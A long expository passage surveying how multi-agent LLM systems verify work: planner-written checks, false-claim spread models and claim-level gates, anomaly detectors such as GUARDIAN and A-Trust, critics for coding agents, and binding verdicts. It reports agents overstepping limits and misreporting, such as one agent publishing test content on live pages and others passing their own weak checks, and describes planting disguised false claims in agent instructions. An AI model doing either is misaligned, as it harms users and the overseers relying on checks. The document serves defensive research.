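Writing the check early does offer some protection. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that wrote specifications for incorrect programs. When a specification accepted the incorrect program, it was more often because the model had copied the program's error than because the specification was too weak. VeriMAP's planner can't copy an executor's error into its first set of checks, because no output exists yet. But it loses this protection when it replans, since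 its input then includes the failed output.

Repeated planning also makes a wrong output more likely to get through, as repeated retries do, because each new plan is another chance to write lax checks. If the executor can't solve a problem and each plan has an independent 20% chance of containing checks that its wrong answer would pass, the chance that a wrong answer passes within five plans is 67%. The paper doesn't report whether later plans had looser checks than earlier ones.

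Training a planner on its own successes could have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 pairs of plans, and in most pairs the preferred plan was one whose run had passed verification. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 44.85% on Olympiads but fell from 78.2% to 64.77% on MultiHopRAG. A run can pass because the work was good or because the plan's checks were easy, and this training signal doesn't fully separate the two.

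### Testing and repairing the checks

Developers can test a generated check before relying on it by running it on outputs they know to be right or wrong, but the choice of examples matters. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checking programs that AI agents had written and tested before submitting. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. In the other eight, the agent submitted the program even though no correct solution had ever passed. Yin and colleagues recommend changing something the task leaves open to see whether the check still accepts the output, then breaking one requirement to see whether the check rejects it. They didn't measure how much this helps.

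One system already automates the second half of that advice. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) adds known-false claims to a program and its generated specification. If the verification software accepts a false claim, the specification is too weak, and the model has to write another. In the Boeing example, a program could change a correct 6.5% to 8.3% and confirm that the assertion fails. This would expose an assertion that accepts any number, but it would expose one with the wrong formula only if the correct value came from somewhere other than the planner.

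Catching a misreading requires going back to the original task. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written procedures into structured workflows. A program first confirms that each item a step reads comes from an earlier step. Models then simulate the written procedure and the structured version on the same test cases, and the compiler compares the outcomes. The equivalent for a VeriMAP plan would be to work through a few examples from the user's own wording and see whether the planned checks accept the results. The models that run the simulation could still misread the task in the same way as the planner.

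If a pipeline performs the same kind of step many times, developers can use labelled examples to repair the checks on that step. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with several sets of Python checks that a model has written, along with outputs labelled right or wrong. In each of 20 rounds, one model call uses the checks' wrong verdicts to find loopholes and overly strict conditions, and another edits the checks. The final sets contain one to six functions.

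F1 scores the checks from 0 to 100 and is high only when they accept most right outputs and few wrong ones. When GPT-5.4 wrote the checks for function-calling tasks, repairing them raised F1 from 30.1 to 85.1, but the higher score seems to come from the same labelled outputs that guided the repairs. On outputs from a different model, the repaired checks scored 49.7, no better than the first draft. On programming tasks, the repairs also helped with a different model's outputs, raising F1 from 43.9 to 78.7. Developers therefore need fresh labelled outputs to test repaired checks, particularly after changing the model that does the work, but a plan written for a single task has none.

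The response to a rejection could also depend on its cause. VeriMAP always retries first and then replans. *Meta-Agent* (2026), a system that builds other agents, sorts failures into three types. It rewrites the code if the code departs from its specification, repeats its research if its information about an external service is wrong, and replans if the problem is in the contract between agents. None of the three types covers a check that is itself wrong.

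*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a way to test a judge's rejection of program code. When the judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the system runs both versions on tests and overturns the rejection if the original passes. A pipeline could test planned checks in a similar way. If a check rejects two attempts in a row, a second model could use the original task to decide whether the check or the output is wrong.

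## Tracking single claims through agent conversations

In VeriMAP's plans, results only move forward, so a gate checks each output before it reaches the next step. Many other systems let agents read each other's messages over several rounds. A false claim can then return to the agent that made it, reworded and apparently confirmed by other agents. A gate in such a system has to recognise the reworded claim and determine whether anyone has checked it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this situation and a mathematical model of how a false claim spreads.

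### What counts as adopting a claim

The study follows one false claim at a time, each reduced to the smallest statement that can be wrong by itself. The claim may contradict the facts or misreport the evidence, for example by attributing to a log file something the file doesn't contain.

An agent adopts the claim if its output states, implies or depends on the claim. In the Boeing example, an analyst agent that writes that costs rose by 20% has adopted the false cost of $71.2 billion without repeating it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. This definition covers the derived errors that Singh and Pawar's count of surviving numbers could miss.

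The measurements are narrower than the definition. To calibrate their model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword and counted an agent as an adopter when its output contained exactly that codeword. In the runs with false claims, they looked for the planted claim in the agents' outputs and excluded outputs that explicitly rejected it. They acknowledge that a yes-or-no count can miss an agent that only partly absorbs a false premise.

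### How the spread model works

The model resembles those that epidemiologists use for infections. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim. The transmission probability β is the chance that reading one adopter's message makes an agent adopt the claim in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, whether through self-correction, outside checks or forgetting. The probability for the next round is then

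sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − product of (1 − β × sⱼ)],

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers adopters that keep the claim. The second covers agents that don't yet hold it and take it from at least one of the others. With β = 0.3, an agent that reads two certain adopters takes up the claim with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

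While adopters are still rare, the equation simplifies. The expected number of adopters eventually grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of the communication graph, the map of who reads whom. The claim spreads if

βρ > δ.

The spectral radius measures how strongly the connections multiply a signal. In an example with three agents, each agent starts with the number 1. In every round, each agent's number becomes the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per round, over many rounds.

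| Who reads whom | The three numbers, round by round | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| A hub and two workers, reading in both directions | (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (4, 2, 2), (4, 4, 4) | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Everyone reads everyone | (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (4, 4, 4) | 2 |

With the hub, the numbers double every two rounds, so the growth factor per round, ρ, is √2. Suppose β is 0.06 and δ is 0.1. With the hub, βρ is 0.085, which is less than δ, so the claim dies out. If everyone reads everyone, ρ is 2 and βρ is 0.12, so the claim spreads, even though the agents are no more likely to accept what they read.

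### Why the criterion fails for one-way chains

In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so the numbers fall to zero, as they do in any graph without loops. This makes βρ zero, so the condition for spreading can't hold, however readily the agents believe each other. Yet in the study's layered setting, a one-way chain of five agents, coverage (the average share of agents that had adopted the codeword by the end) reached 92%.

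The mathematics is consistent because the criterion describes long-run growth. It predicts whether a claim will sustain itself in a long conversation, but not how far it will spread in a short one. A claim in a chain must eventually fade because it can't return to earlier agents and renew itself. But at the chain's fitted recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent's probability of holding the claim takes about 138 rounds to halve, and the experiment lasted only five.

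For a pipeline that runs once from start to finish, the chance that a claim passes every handoff is more useful. The fitted transmission probability for the chain was 0.92, so over four handoffs in a single pass, the last agent would adopt the claim 72% of the time (0.92⁴ = 0.72) despite a spectral radius of zero. A gate after the first agent that stops 80% of false claims would lower this to 14%. Singh and Pawar's pipeline and VeriMAP's plans are both loop-free, so the criterion doesn't help decide where they need gates.

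The criterion also does little to distinguish between graphs with loops, because the fitted recovery rates were all close to zero, and at such rates nearly any loop meets the condition. In the five-agent star, which has a hub and four workers, βρ was 1.34 and δ was 0. When every agent read every other agent, βρ was 1.48 and δ was 0.025. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

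The model matched the codeword runs well, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points for the chain. But this is a weak test, because each fit adjusted two parameters to match four averages. The fits also started every agent at the average coverage from the first round, rather than starting with one agent holding the codeword, so they provide little evidence about the first handoff. On logs of runs with planted false claims, the typical error was about 17 points.

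### Claims in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues next placed an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's standing instructions and ran teams built with six popular frameworks. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% had in LangChain. The teams included reviewers, but assigning an agent that role didn't reliably stop the claim from spreading.

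This setting makes the claim more likely to spread, because agents normally trust their instructions. A plainly worded false claim sent as an ordinary message seldom reached the final output, even without a defence. Versions disguised as legitimate reached the output in more than three quarters of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the share was 32% to 52%.

The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct as a conversation goes on. Its evidence is that agents had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated text before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at step 6. A longer wait would produce this result even if late corrections worked perfectly, so the claim remains untested.

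### From a message to a list of checked claims

The defence is a program that reads each agent's outgoing messages before the other agents receive them. It leaves the connections between agents unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini first splits each message into claims that a checker can assess separately.

The program then looks up each claim in a lineage graph, a running record of the claims that agents have made. Each entry holds the claim's source and time, its links to claims that support or contradict it, and whether the program has confirmed it. Provenance records for retrieved documents identify where a claim came from, and the lineage graph adds what happened to it afterwards. A small model called DeBERTa-v3-small compares the new claim with the confirmed ones and gives it one of three labels:

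- Green, if it follows from confirmed claims
- Red, if it contradicts them
- Yellow, if neither is the case.

How the program treats yellow claims depends on the mode. In Speed mode, it passes them on with a warning that they are uncertain. In Balanced mode, it verifies yellow claims from agents that merge, summarise or decide, and only tags the rest. In Strict mode, it verifies them all. To verify a claim, the program searches a knowledge base for evidence and prompts GPT-4o mini for a verdict. It then adds claims that pass to the confirmed ones, marks false ones red, and leaves unresolved ones yellow.

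If any claim is red, the program returns the whole message to the sender with the red claims, the evidence against them and an instruction to rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it drops any claims that are still red and sends the rest, adding a stronger warning to any that are still yellow.

Suppose the researcher agent gives Boeing's 2022 costs as $71.2 billion. If the lineage graph contains the filing's $63.1 billion as a confirmed claim, the program marks the researcher's figure red and sends the message back. If the graph contains nothing on the subject, the program marks the figure yellow. Strict mode then looks it up, while Speed mode lets it through with a tag. When the analyst and the writer later repeat the figure, it remains unconfirmed because the program doesn't count repetition as evidence.

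The comparison with confirmed claims can give wrong results. Xie and colleagues tested several models on human-labelled claims, most of them from real agent logs. The percentages they report are consistent with a set of only 52 claims, 8 of them supported. If so, DeBERTa-v3-small accepted five claims, four of them correctly, and missed half of the supported ones. Missing a supported claim is a cautious error, since the claim becomes yellow and may then need verification. GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted 20.5% of the unsupported claims. The defence still relies on it for the final verdict on yellow claims, though with retrieved evidence.

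### What the defence prevented

The main test used three frameworks and 60 tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. Each task ran twice with each of three versions of a false claim, one plain and two disguised. The comparison included three other defences: reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it; AGrail, a guardrail that judges whole messages; and the control-flow guard, which checks which agent may act next.

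| Defence | Final output free of the claim | The same, disguised claims only | Usable output free of the claim | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 86% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 90% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Reflection | 32% | 6% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 69% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
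| Control-flow guard | 76% | 68% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The paper's headline result, that the defence prevents final adoption in at least 89% of runs, is the average for Speed mode. It includes the plain claims, which mostly fail to be adopted even without a defence. Individual results also vary widely. In Speed mode, the framework LangGraph kept one of the disguised claims out of only 58.3% of final outputs.

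Reflection barely helped against disguised claims, probably because the sender had no new evidence when it reread its message. AGrail and the control-flow guard kept many outputs clean, but mainly by preventing the agents from finishing their work. AGrail replaces an unsafe message with a placeholder, so the next agent also loses any true content in the message. This supports checking single claims, as did the strip filtering in Corrective RAG. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to AGrail and the control-flow guard, since Xie and colleagues adapted both to a new task.

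The study counted an output as usable if it was complete and free of the planted claim, whether or not it solved the task. It reports no runs of the defence without a planted claim, so the false rejection rate in normal use is unknown, as is the number of true statements that agents removed when told to rewrite.

Protection requires many more tokens. In the paper's ablation tests, which remove parts of a system to measure their effect, an unprotected run used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. Speed mode used roughly three times as many tokens and Strict mode nearly eight times, although the two sets of runs may not match exactly. Strict mode also did worse than Speed mode on general knowledge questions, keeping 89.4% of outputs clean compared with 92.8%.

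### Detection without blocking

The ablation tests started from Strict mode.

| Version | Final output free of the claim | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking and rewriting | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

The version that checked claims but blocked nothing used almost five times as many tokens as no defence, with almost no benefit. Singh and Pawar's gates did much better with notes alone, perhaps because their notes contained the right value. Any yes-or-no outcome with a 40% success rate has a standard deviation of 49 points, so that spread isn't a sign of unusual instability in the 40.0% result, although Xie and colleagues treat the result as uncertain because of it.

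Speed mode verifies nothing, so a new claim can turn red only by contradicting something the program has already confirmed. The paper doesn't explain where the first confirmed claims come from. If warnings alone do little, as the ablation suggests, most planted claims in Speed mode must have contradicted facts in the record from the start. The tool or data source each task required would have been an obvious fact to include.

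A deployed system may have no such record, and Speed mode would let through a false claim about a subject the record doesn't cover, with only a tag attached. The other two modes depend on the knowledge base in a similar way. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base, and the results would probably be worse with one that only partly covers the agents' work.

In LangGraph, the defence's Speed mode lowered the spread model's fitted transmission probability from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. The recovery rate also fell, from 0.08 to 0, although the defence was designed partly to raise it. The fits therefore suggest that the defence keeps agents from adopting the claim, but not that it helps them drop it.

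By the criterion, the claim should still have spread with the defence, because βρ exceeded δ by 0.12. Early adoption would double about every six rounds, compared with every 1.4 rounds without the defence. Slowing a claim's growth can be enough to contain it in a short conversation, but a team of agents that runs for hundreds of rounds would also need recovery.

### Hubs that check and hubs that only pass claims on

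In two frameworks with a central coordinator, LangGraph and CrewAI, Xie and colleagues also varied where the false claim started. When it started in the coordinator, every agent adopted it. When it started in a worker, the adoption rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. These results seem to conflict with the scaling study by Kim and colleagues, in which teams with an orchestrator made fewer factual errors than independent agents.

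The two studies tested errors from different sources. In the scaling study, errors typically began with the workers. Both designs combined the workers' outputs at a single point, but only the orchestrator checked them there. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference in how errors spread to this check. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the false claim was already in the coordinator's instructions, and nothing checked what the coordinator sent to the workers.

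The spectral radius can't express this difference, because it counts connections and ignores what happens at them. The model can, if each direction has its own transmission probability. For a hub with two workers, βρ then becomes

√(2 × b_in × b_out),

where b_in applies to claims going from a worker to the hub and b_out to claims going from the hub to a worker. With both at 0.3, the result is 0.42. If the hub rejects four out of five false claims from its workers, b_in drops to 0.06 and the result to 0.19. But a claim that starts in the hub still reaches each worker with probability 0.3 in the next round. An orchestrator that checks its workers therefore protects the team from their mistakes but not from its own, and its outgoing messages need a separate gate.

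Balanced mode provides such a gate, since it verifies uncertain claims from hubs. In LangGraph, it raised the share of clean outputs for one disguised claim from 58.3% to 85.8%, about the same as Strict mode. In AutoGen, where all agents share one conversation, it made no real difference. For the other disguised claim in LangGraph, all three modes reached exactly 76.7%, so more verification didn't prevent some failures. Balanced mode also used as many tokens as Strict mode in LangGraph, probably because nearly everything passes through the hub.

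The low adoption rates for claims that started in a worker don't prove that the coordinators checked anything. LangGraph's coordinator calls one worker at a time, so it may not have called the affected worker or may not have used its answer.

### Scoring messages by pattern

Two other defences look for signs of trouble in the conversation itself, without a knowledge base. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, represent a debate as a graph. Each node represents one agent in one round and contains an embedding of that agent's answer, and each edge represents a message. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the graph. Answers and connections that fit the general pattern are easy to reconstruct, so a large reconstruction error marks an agent as an anomaly. The system removes the agent with the highest anomaly score before the next round.

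In one run on a mathematics problem, GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent after the first round and an agent with a hallucinated answer after the second. The remaining two agents agreed on the right answer. Across four datasets and three kinds of error, the detection rate ranged from 67% to 95%. This rate is the share of removed agents that were faulty, with early rounds weighted more heavily. It does not measure what share of the faulty agents were removed.

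Removing agents also saves model calls. With GPT-4o on mathematics problems and one malicious agent, GUARDIAN answered 72.1% correctly with 4.4 calls, compared with 45.2% and 8 calls for an ordinary debate. But DyLAN, an existing method that selects agents during a run and stops once they agree, reached 70.3% with 4.5 calls, so most of the improvement over debate doesn't require anomaly detection.

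GUARDIAN measures how unusual an answer is and never compares it with outside evidence. If three agents give the same false answer and the fourth is right, the fourth may look like the anomaly. Removing an agent also discards any true claims it made.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, a method that checks a message using a language model's attention weights as it reads the message. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. A model has many sets of them, called heads, and some respond more strongly to particular faults. The researchers collected more than 20,000 messages, including examples of six faults: factual error, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor writing. For each fault, they trained a simple statistical classifier to score messages from the attention weights. A-Trust filters out a message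 if any of the six scores exceeds its threshold.

With a small Llama model reading the messages, A-Trust caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages and flagged 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attack. A model asked to rate the same messages caught between 50% and 68%. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.7 seconds for the rating method. The agents can use a closed model because a separate open model reads their messages. In a test with GPT-4o agents, detection remained at about 79% or higher.

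The system also records each agent's violations and removes any agent with violations in more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule found every malicious agent and removed no honest one. It works for agents that misbehave constantly, but a single serious mistake by an honest agent would not trigger it.

A-Trust is weakest at judging factual errors. At the chosen threshold, its factual classifier caught 91% of false messages but also wrongly flagged 33% of messages without a factual error. For the other five faults, the false-positive rate was 10% or lower. The reading model may lack the relevant facts, so He and colleagues send messages with uncertain factual scores to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with a web search.

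## Coding agents: tests, critics and self-checks

Checking whether a message is true usually means looking something up. Code is easier to check in one respect, because a gate can run it and compare the result with the expected one. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of, and with coding agents the author is often the model that wrote the code.

### Early software teams and their weak checks

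Two systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, organised language models like a software company. Agents in roles such as manager, programmer and tester passed documents and code to one another, and some of them reviewed or tested the result.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,642 runs from seven systems, including these two, on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the records and derived a list of 14 types of failure, known as MAST. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set. Its labels matched human labels 94% of the time, though it found only 77% of the failures that the humans had marked.

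System design faults, such as repeating finished steps, made up 44% of the labelled failures, and faults in how the agents worked together made up 32%. The remaining 23.5% were verification faults: incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), and runs that ended too early (6.2%). These shares don't measure how many failures better checks could have stopped. For example, an agent ignoring the specification counts as a design fault, even though its output also got past every check in the system.

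Reviewing agents often confirmed only that the code compiled or that no to-do comments remained, even when their instructions called for a thorough review. One chess program from ChatDev passed its reviews despite being unusable, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that compared the program with the user's overall goal, ChatDev's task success improved by 15.6%. Clearer role descriptions, with the same model, improved it by 9.4%. Completion rates stayed low after both changes.

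A better-organised team of agents still needs checks. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and cooperation failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

### Seventeen ways to get work checked

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and determines when its work is finished. The designs fall into four groups, based on when the harness intervenes and what does the checking.

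The tasks came from two benchmarks with automatic graders. In Terminal-Bench, an agent works on a command line on tasks such as configuring a web server. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from open-source software projects. The study used about 30 tasks from each and ran every task three times per design. The seven models were Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. Without added checks, they solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks on average.

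In the table, gains are in percentage points and cost is a multiple of the cost without added checks.

| Group | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders during work (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Completion gates (8) | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 for rejections | 1.48 to 1.56 for rejections |
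| Separate critic (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

The initial instructions told the agent to run its work before finishing and to fix any problems it found, and the reminders repeated this after the agent changed a file. Agents without the reminders ran a recognisable check before editing again after only 6% to 14% of their edits. But a reminder doesn't determine what the agent checks. On one task, Kimi confirmed that a document compiled but missed that it had replaced words it wasn't allowed to change. On another, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its faster database query returned the right rows, but the query was still too slow to pass.

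None of the completion gates tests the agent's work. When the agent tries to stop, the harness sends a fixed message and then accepts the next attempt. Some messages are requests to inspect or run the work. In three of the eight designs, the message is a false report that an automated check has found the task incomplete. After one such report, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect the changes, which explains the higher cost. The extra work sometimes did harm. When asked to recheck a deployment, Kimi published test content on the live pages, left it there and failed the task.

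The critic is a separate model call with a fresh context. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the designs also the full record of the agent's work. It can run the program but not modify it. It is instructed to list the requirements, test each one by running the program, and treat anything it can't confirm as unfinished. Its findings go back to the agent for one revision. Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output costs less than a quarter as much as Qwen3.7-Max's, was the critic for all seven models.

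Every critic design raised average accuracy on both benchmarks, but the ranking within each group is unreliable because, with about 600 runs per design, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three points. The gains also varied widely between models. On SWE-bench, the critic improved Kimi's results by 14 to 21 points, while the other six models gained 2 to 5 points on average.

The comparison doesn't show that the critic's independence caused the gains, because the critic followed a long and demanding procedure while the agents that rechecked their own work received only a few sentences of instructions. A fairer test would give those agents the critic's full instructions.

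On Terminal-Bench, the two Qwen models gained about 12 points from reminders and 13 from the critic, which is also a Qwen model. The other five models gained about 1 point from reminders and 6 from the critic. A critic from a different model family than the agent may have a larger advantage over reminders because it makes different mistakes, but two Qwen models are too few to settle the question.

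Additional reviewing brought diminishing gains. One critic and one round gave 62.7% on Terminal-Bench, two rounds gave 65.6%, and four critics or four rounds gave about 66%. Four critics cost less than four rounds ($0.62 versus $0.77 per run) because with several critics the agent revises once, after receiving all the objections. A second round lowered Kimi's score from 60.7% to 58.3%.

Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 18 visual tasks, such as games and three-dimensional scenes, where human raters compared results without knowing which design had produced them. The share of comparisons won with a critic exceeded the share lost by 13 to 24 points. Most of that margin came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, whose own margin was 71 to 92 points. The other six models averaged 4 to 13 points.

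### A test that shares the program's misreading

One Terminal-Bench task asks for a regular expression, which is a pattern that finds matching text. It has to find dates in those lines of a log that contain an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network. MiniMax-M2.5 took this to mean a date that comes after the address. With the details of addresses and dates left out, its pattern was

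`ADDRESS.*(DATE)`

where `.*` stands for any text in between. The agent then wrote tests such as the line `192.168.1.1 2023-05-15`, and the pattern found the date. All 39 tests in its last round passed, and the official grader rejected the pattern. The tests contained the same misreading as the program, so they could only confirm it.

In another run of the same task, the critic tried the line `logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1`. According to the task, the pattern should find the date, but it found nothing. The agent's first repair failed its own test. A later one passed the grader and had roughly this form:

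`^(?=.*ADDRESS).*(DATE)`

The part in the first pair of brackets only requires an address somewhere in the line. The search for the date then starts again from the beginning.

| Check on the first pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The pattern is valid and runs | Pass |
| The agent's 39 tests | Pass |
| Further tests that put the address first | Pass |
| The critic's line, with the date first | Fail |
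| The agent's own lines, with date and address swapped | Fail |

A program could carry out the check in the last row without knowing any right answers. The task doesn't specify an order, so swapping the two items in a line with one date shouldn't change what the pattern finds, though someone still has to notice that the order is unspecified. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a checking program the same way, by varying something the task leaves open.

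A critic helps only if it reads the task differently from the agent, and a planner's tests can likewise miss an error when the planner misunderstood the task. An agent can sometimes find such an error without a critic. In a third run, MiniMax received a false message that an automated check had found its work incomplete. It ran 26 more tests of its own, which all passed, then tried a line with the date first and found the error. A recheck can therefore reveal a shared misreading, though the message did not tell the agent what to look for.

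### How often an agent's own check is right

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable self-written tests are for ten models, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model attempted all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks three times in the same simple harness, which didn't tell it to test its work.

An agent usually changes its solution after checking it, so the final grade doesn't show whether the check was right. Luo and colleagues therefore used three judge models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, and to label the outcome of its first round of checks. They repeated the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official grader there. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the judges' labels were right 77% to 87% of the time.

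| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9% to 71.5% |
| Right solutions that passed the check | 90.3% | 86.8% to 93.1% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.5% | 29.8% to 67.3% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 23.7% to 75.7% |

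The second row is the share of wrong solutions that the check caught, and the third implies that it rejected just under 10% of right ones. These rates are moderate, yet only about 52% of the solutions that passed were right, because only 32% of first solutions were right. Out of 1,000 first solutions, of which 319 are right, such a check passes about 288 right and 263 wrong ones. If 900 were right, the same check would pass 812 right and 39 wrong ones, so 95% of what it passed would be right. But it would also reject 88 right solutions and only 61 wrong ones.

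Stronger models did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 exposed 49.6% of its wrong first solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B exposed 69.8%. This is probably because a weak model makes many obvious errors, such as a program that doesn't run, while the errors left in a strong model's work are harder to find. GPT-5.5 made up for this by repairing 75% of the errors it exposed, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

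Agents may have recognised fewer than 61% of the errors, because the judges counted an error as exposed when the output of a check contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first. Some failed repairs may therefore be errors that the agent overlooked. The catch and repair rates also cover only the first round of checks. Multiplying each model's share of wrong first solutions by its catch rate and its repair rate gives an average improvement of between 18 and 19 points. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first solution and the end of the run, so later rounds probably found many of the errors that the first had missed.

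Across the ten models, the repair rate and the final accuracy were almost perfectly correlated. But repairs count toward final accuracy, and more capable models do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that teaching a model to repair its work would raise its accuracy by as much as the correlation suggests.

Luo and colleagues tested a training method as a remedy. A smaller model, the student, works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, the teacher, then takes over the session, checks the solution and repairs it if necessary. The researchers kept the sessions that ended with a correct result and trained the student only on the teacher's part. The usual method trains the student on sessions that the teacher carried out from start to finish, so the student learns to check solutions like the teacher's, which contain different errors from its own.

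| Student | Before training | Trained on full teacher sessions | Trained on teacher takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, which was unlike the training tasks, full teacher sessions lowered the students' scores by 6 to 26 points. Takeovers changed the scores by −2.2 to +4.3 points.

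Of the average gain of 12.7 points, 7.2 came from checks and repairs and 5.5 from better first solutions, even though the training data covered only what happened after the first solution. The trained models wrote several times more text but took fewer turns, so their total token use stayed about the same or fell. The method needs thousands of tasks with a trustworthy grader, because the grader determines which sessions to keep.

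### Program checks, judges and binding verdicts

In all these self-checks, the agent decides what to do with the result. It can ignore a failed test, change the test or declare the task finished. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose an agent design in which checking is a separate part of the system. They count something as verification only if it meets four conditions:

- Another component than the one that produced the output gives the verdict.
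- The verdict is binding, which means that a control program enforces it and the agent can't overrule it.
- Each check covers one level of the specification, such as a single step, the plan or the original request, so a rejection indicates where the fault arose.
- Each level has a limited number of retries, and when they run out the system declines to answer and names the level that failed.

An agent that tests its own work fails the first condition. The critic in Zhang and colleagues' study meets the first but not the second, because the harness accepts the agent's next version after an objection without another review. In one run, the critic confirmed that a program didn't clean up properly after a user cancelled it. The agent ran out of time before finishing the repair, and the faulty program became the final result. If the critic's verdict had been binding, the run would have ended as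 a reported failure, which a later step in a pipeline could have handled.

Afoud and Wu divide each check into two parts. The first is a deterministic gate, which is ordinary code such as a compiler, a test runner or a format rule. It always gives the same verdict on the same output and needs no model call. The second is a judge, which examines only outputs that pass the gate, and only for questions that code can't answer. The control program enforces the judge's verdict regardless of how good the judge is.

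Their pilot study didn't involve code and used only five questions, each of which required linking four facts from a set of 20 paragraphs. Llama 3.1 8B played every role.

| Version | Runs | Right | Stopped or declined | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| With a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| With deterministic gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| With gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
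| With gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The eight correct answers out of ten are only as informative as four out of five, because each question ran twice with identical results. The version with gates also had loop controls, one of which refused to repeat an identical tool call. The plain agent often failed by making the same call until it reached a limit, so that control alone might have prevented the collapse. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test the gates and loop controls separately.

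The gates rejected 24 outputs, and in 8 cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. The judge that examined answers rejected three and led to one correction, when it caught an unfilled placeholder in place of an answer. The researchers later wrote a three-line gate to catch this fault. They suggest using judges during development and turning each recurring error into a gate, so that judges handle only questions of meaning at run time. In informal tests with larger models, the errors that got past the gates were mostly errors of meaning, such as a plausible name that the evidence didn't support.

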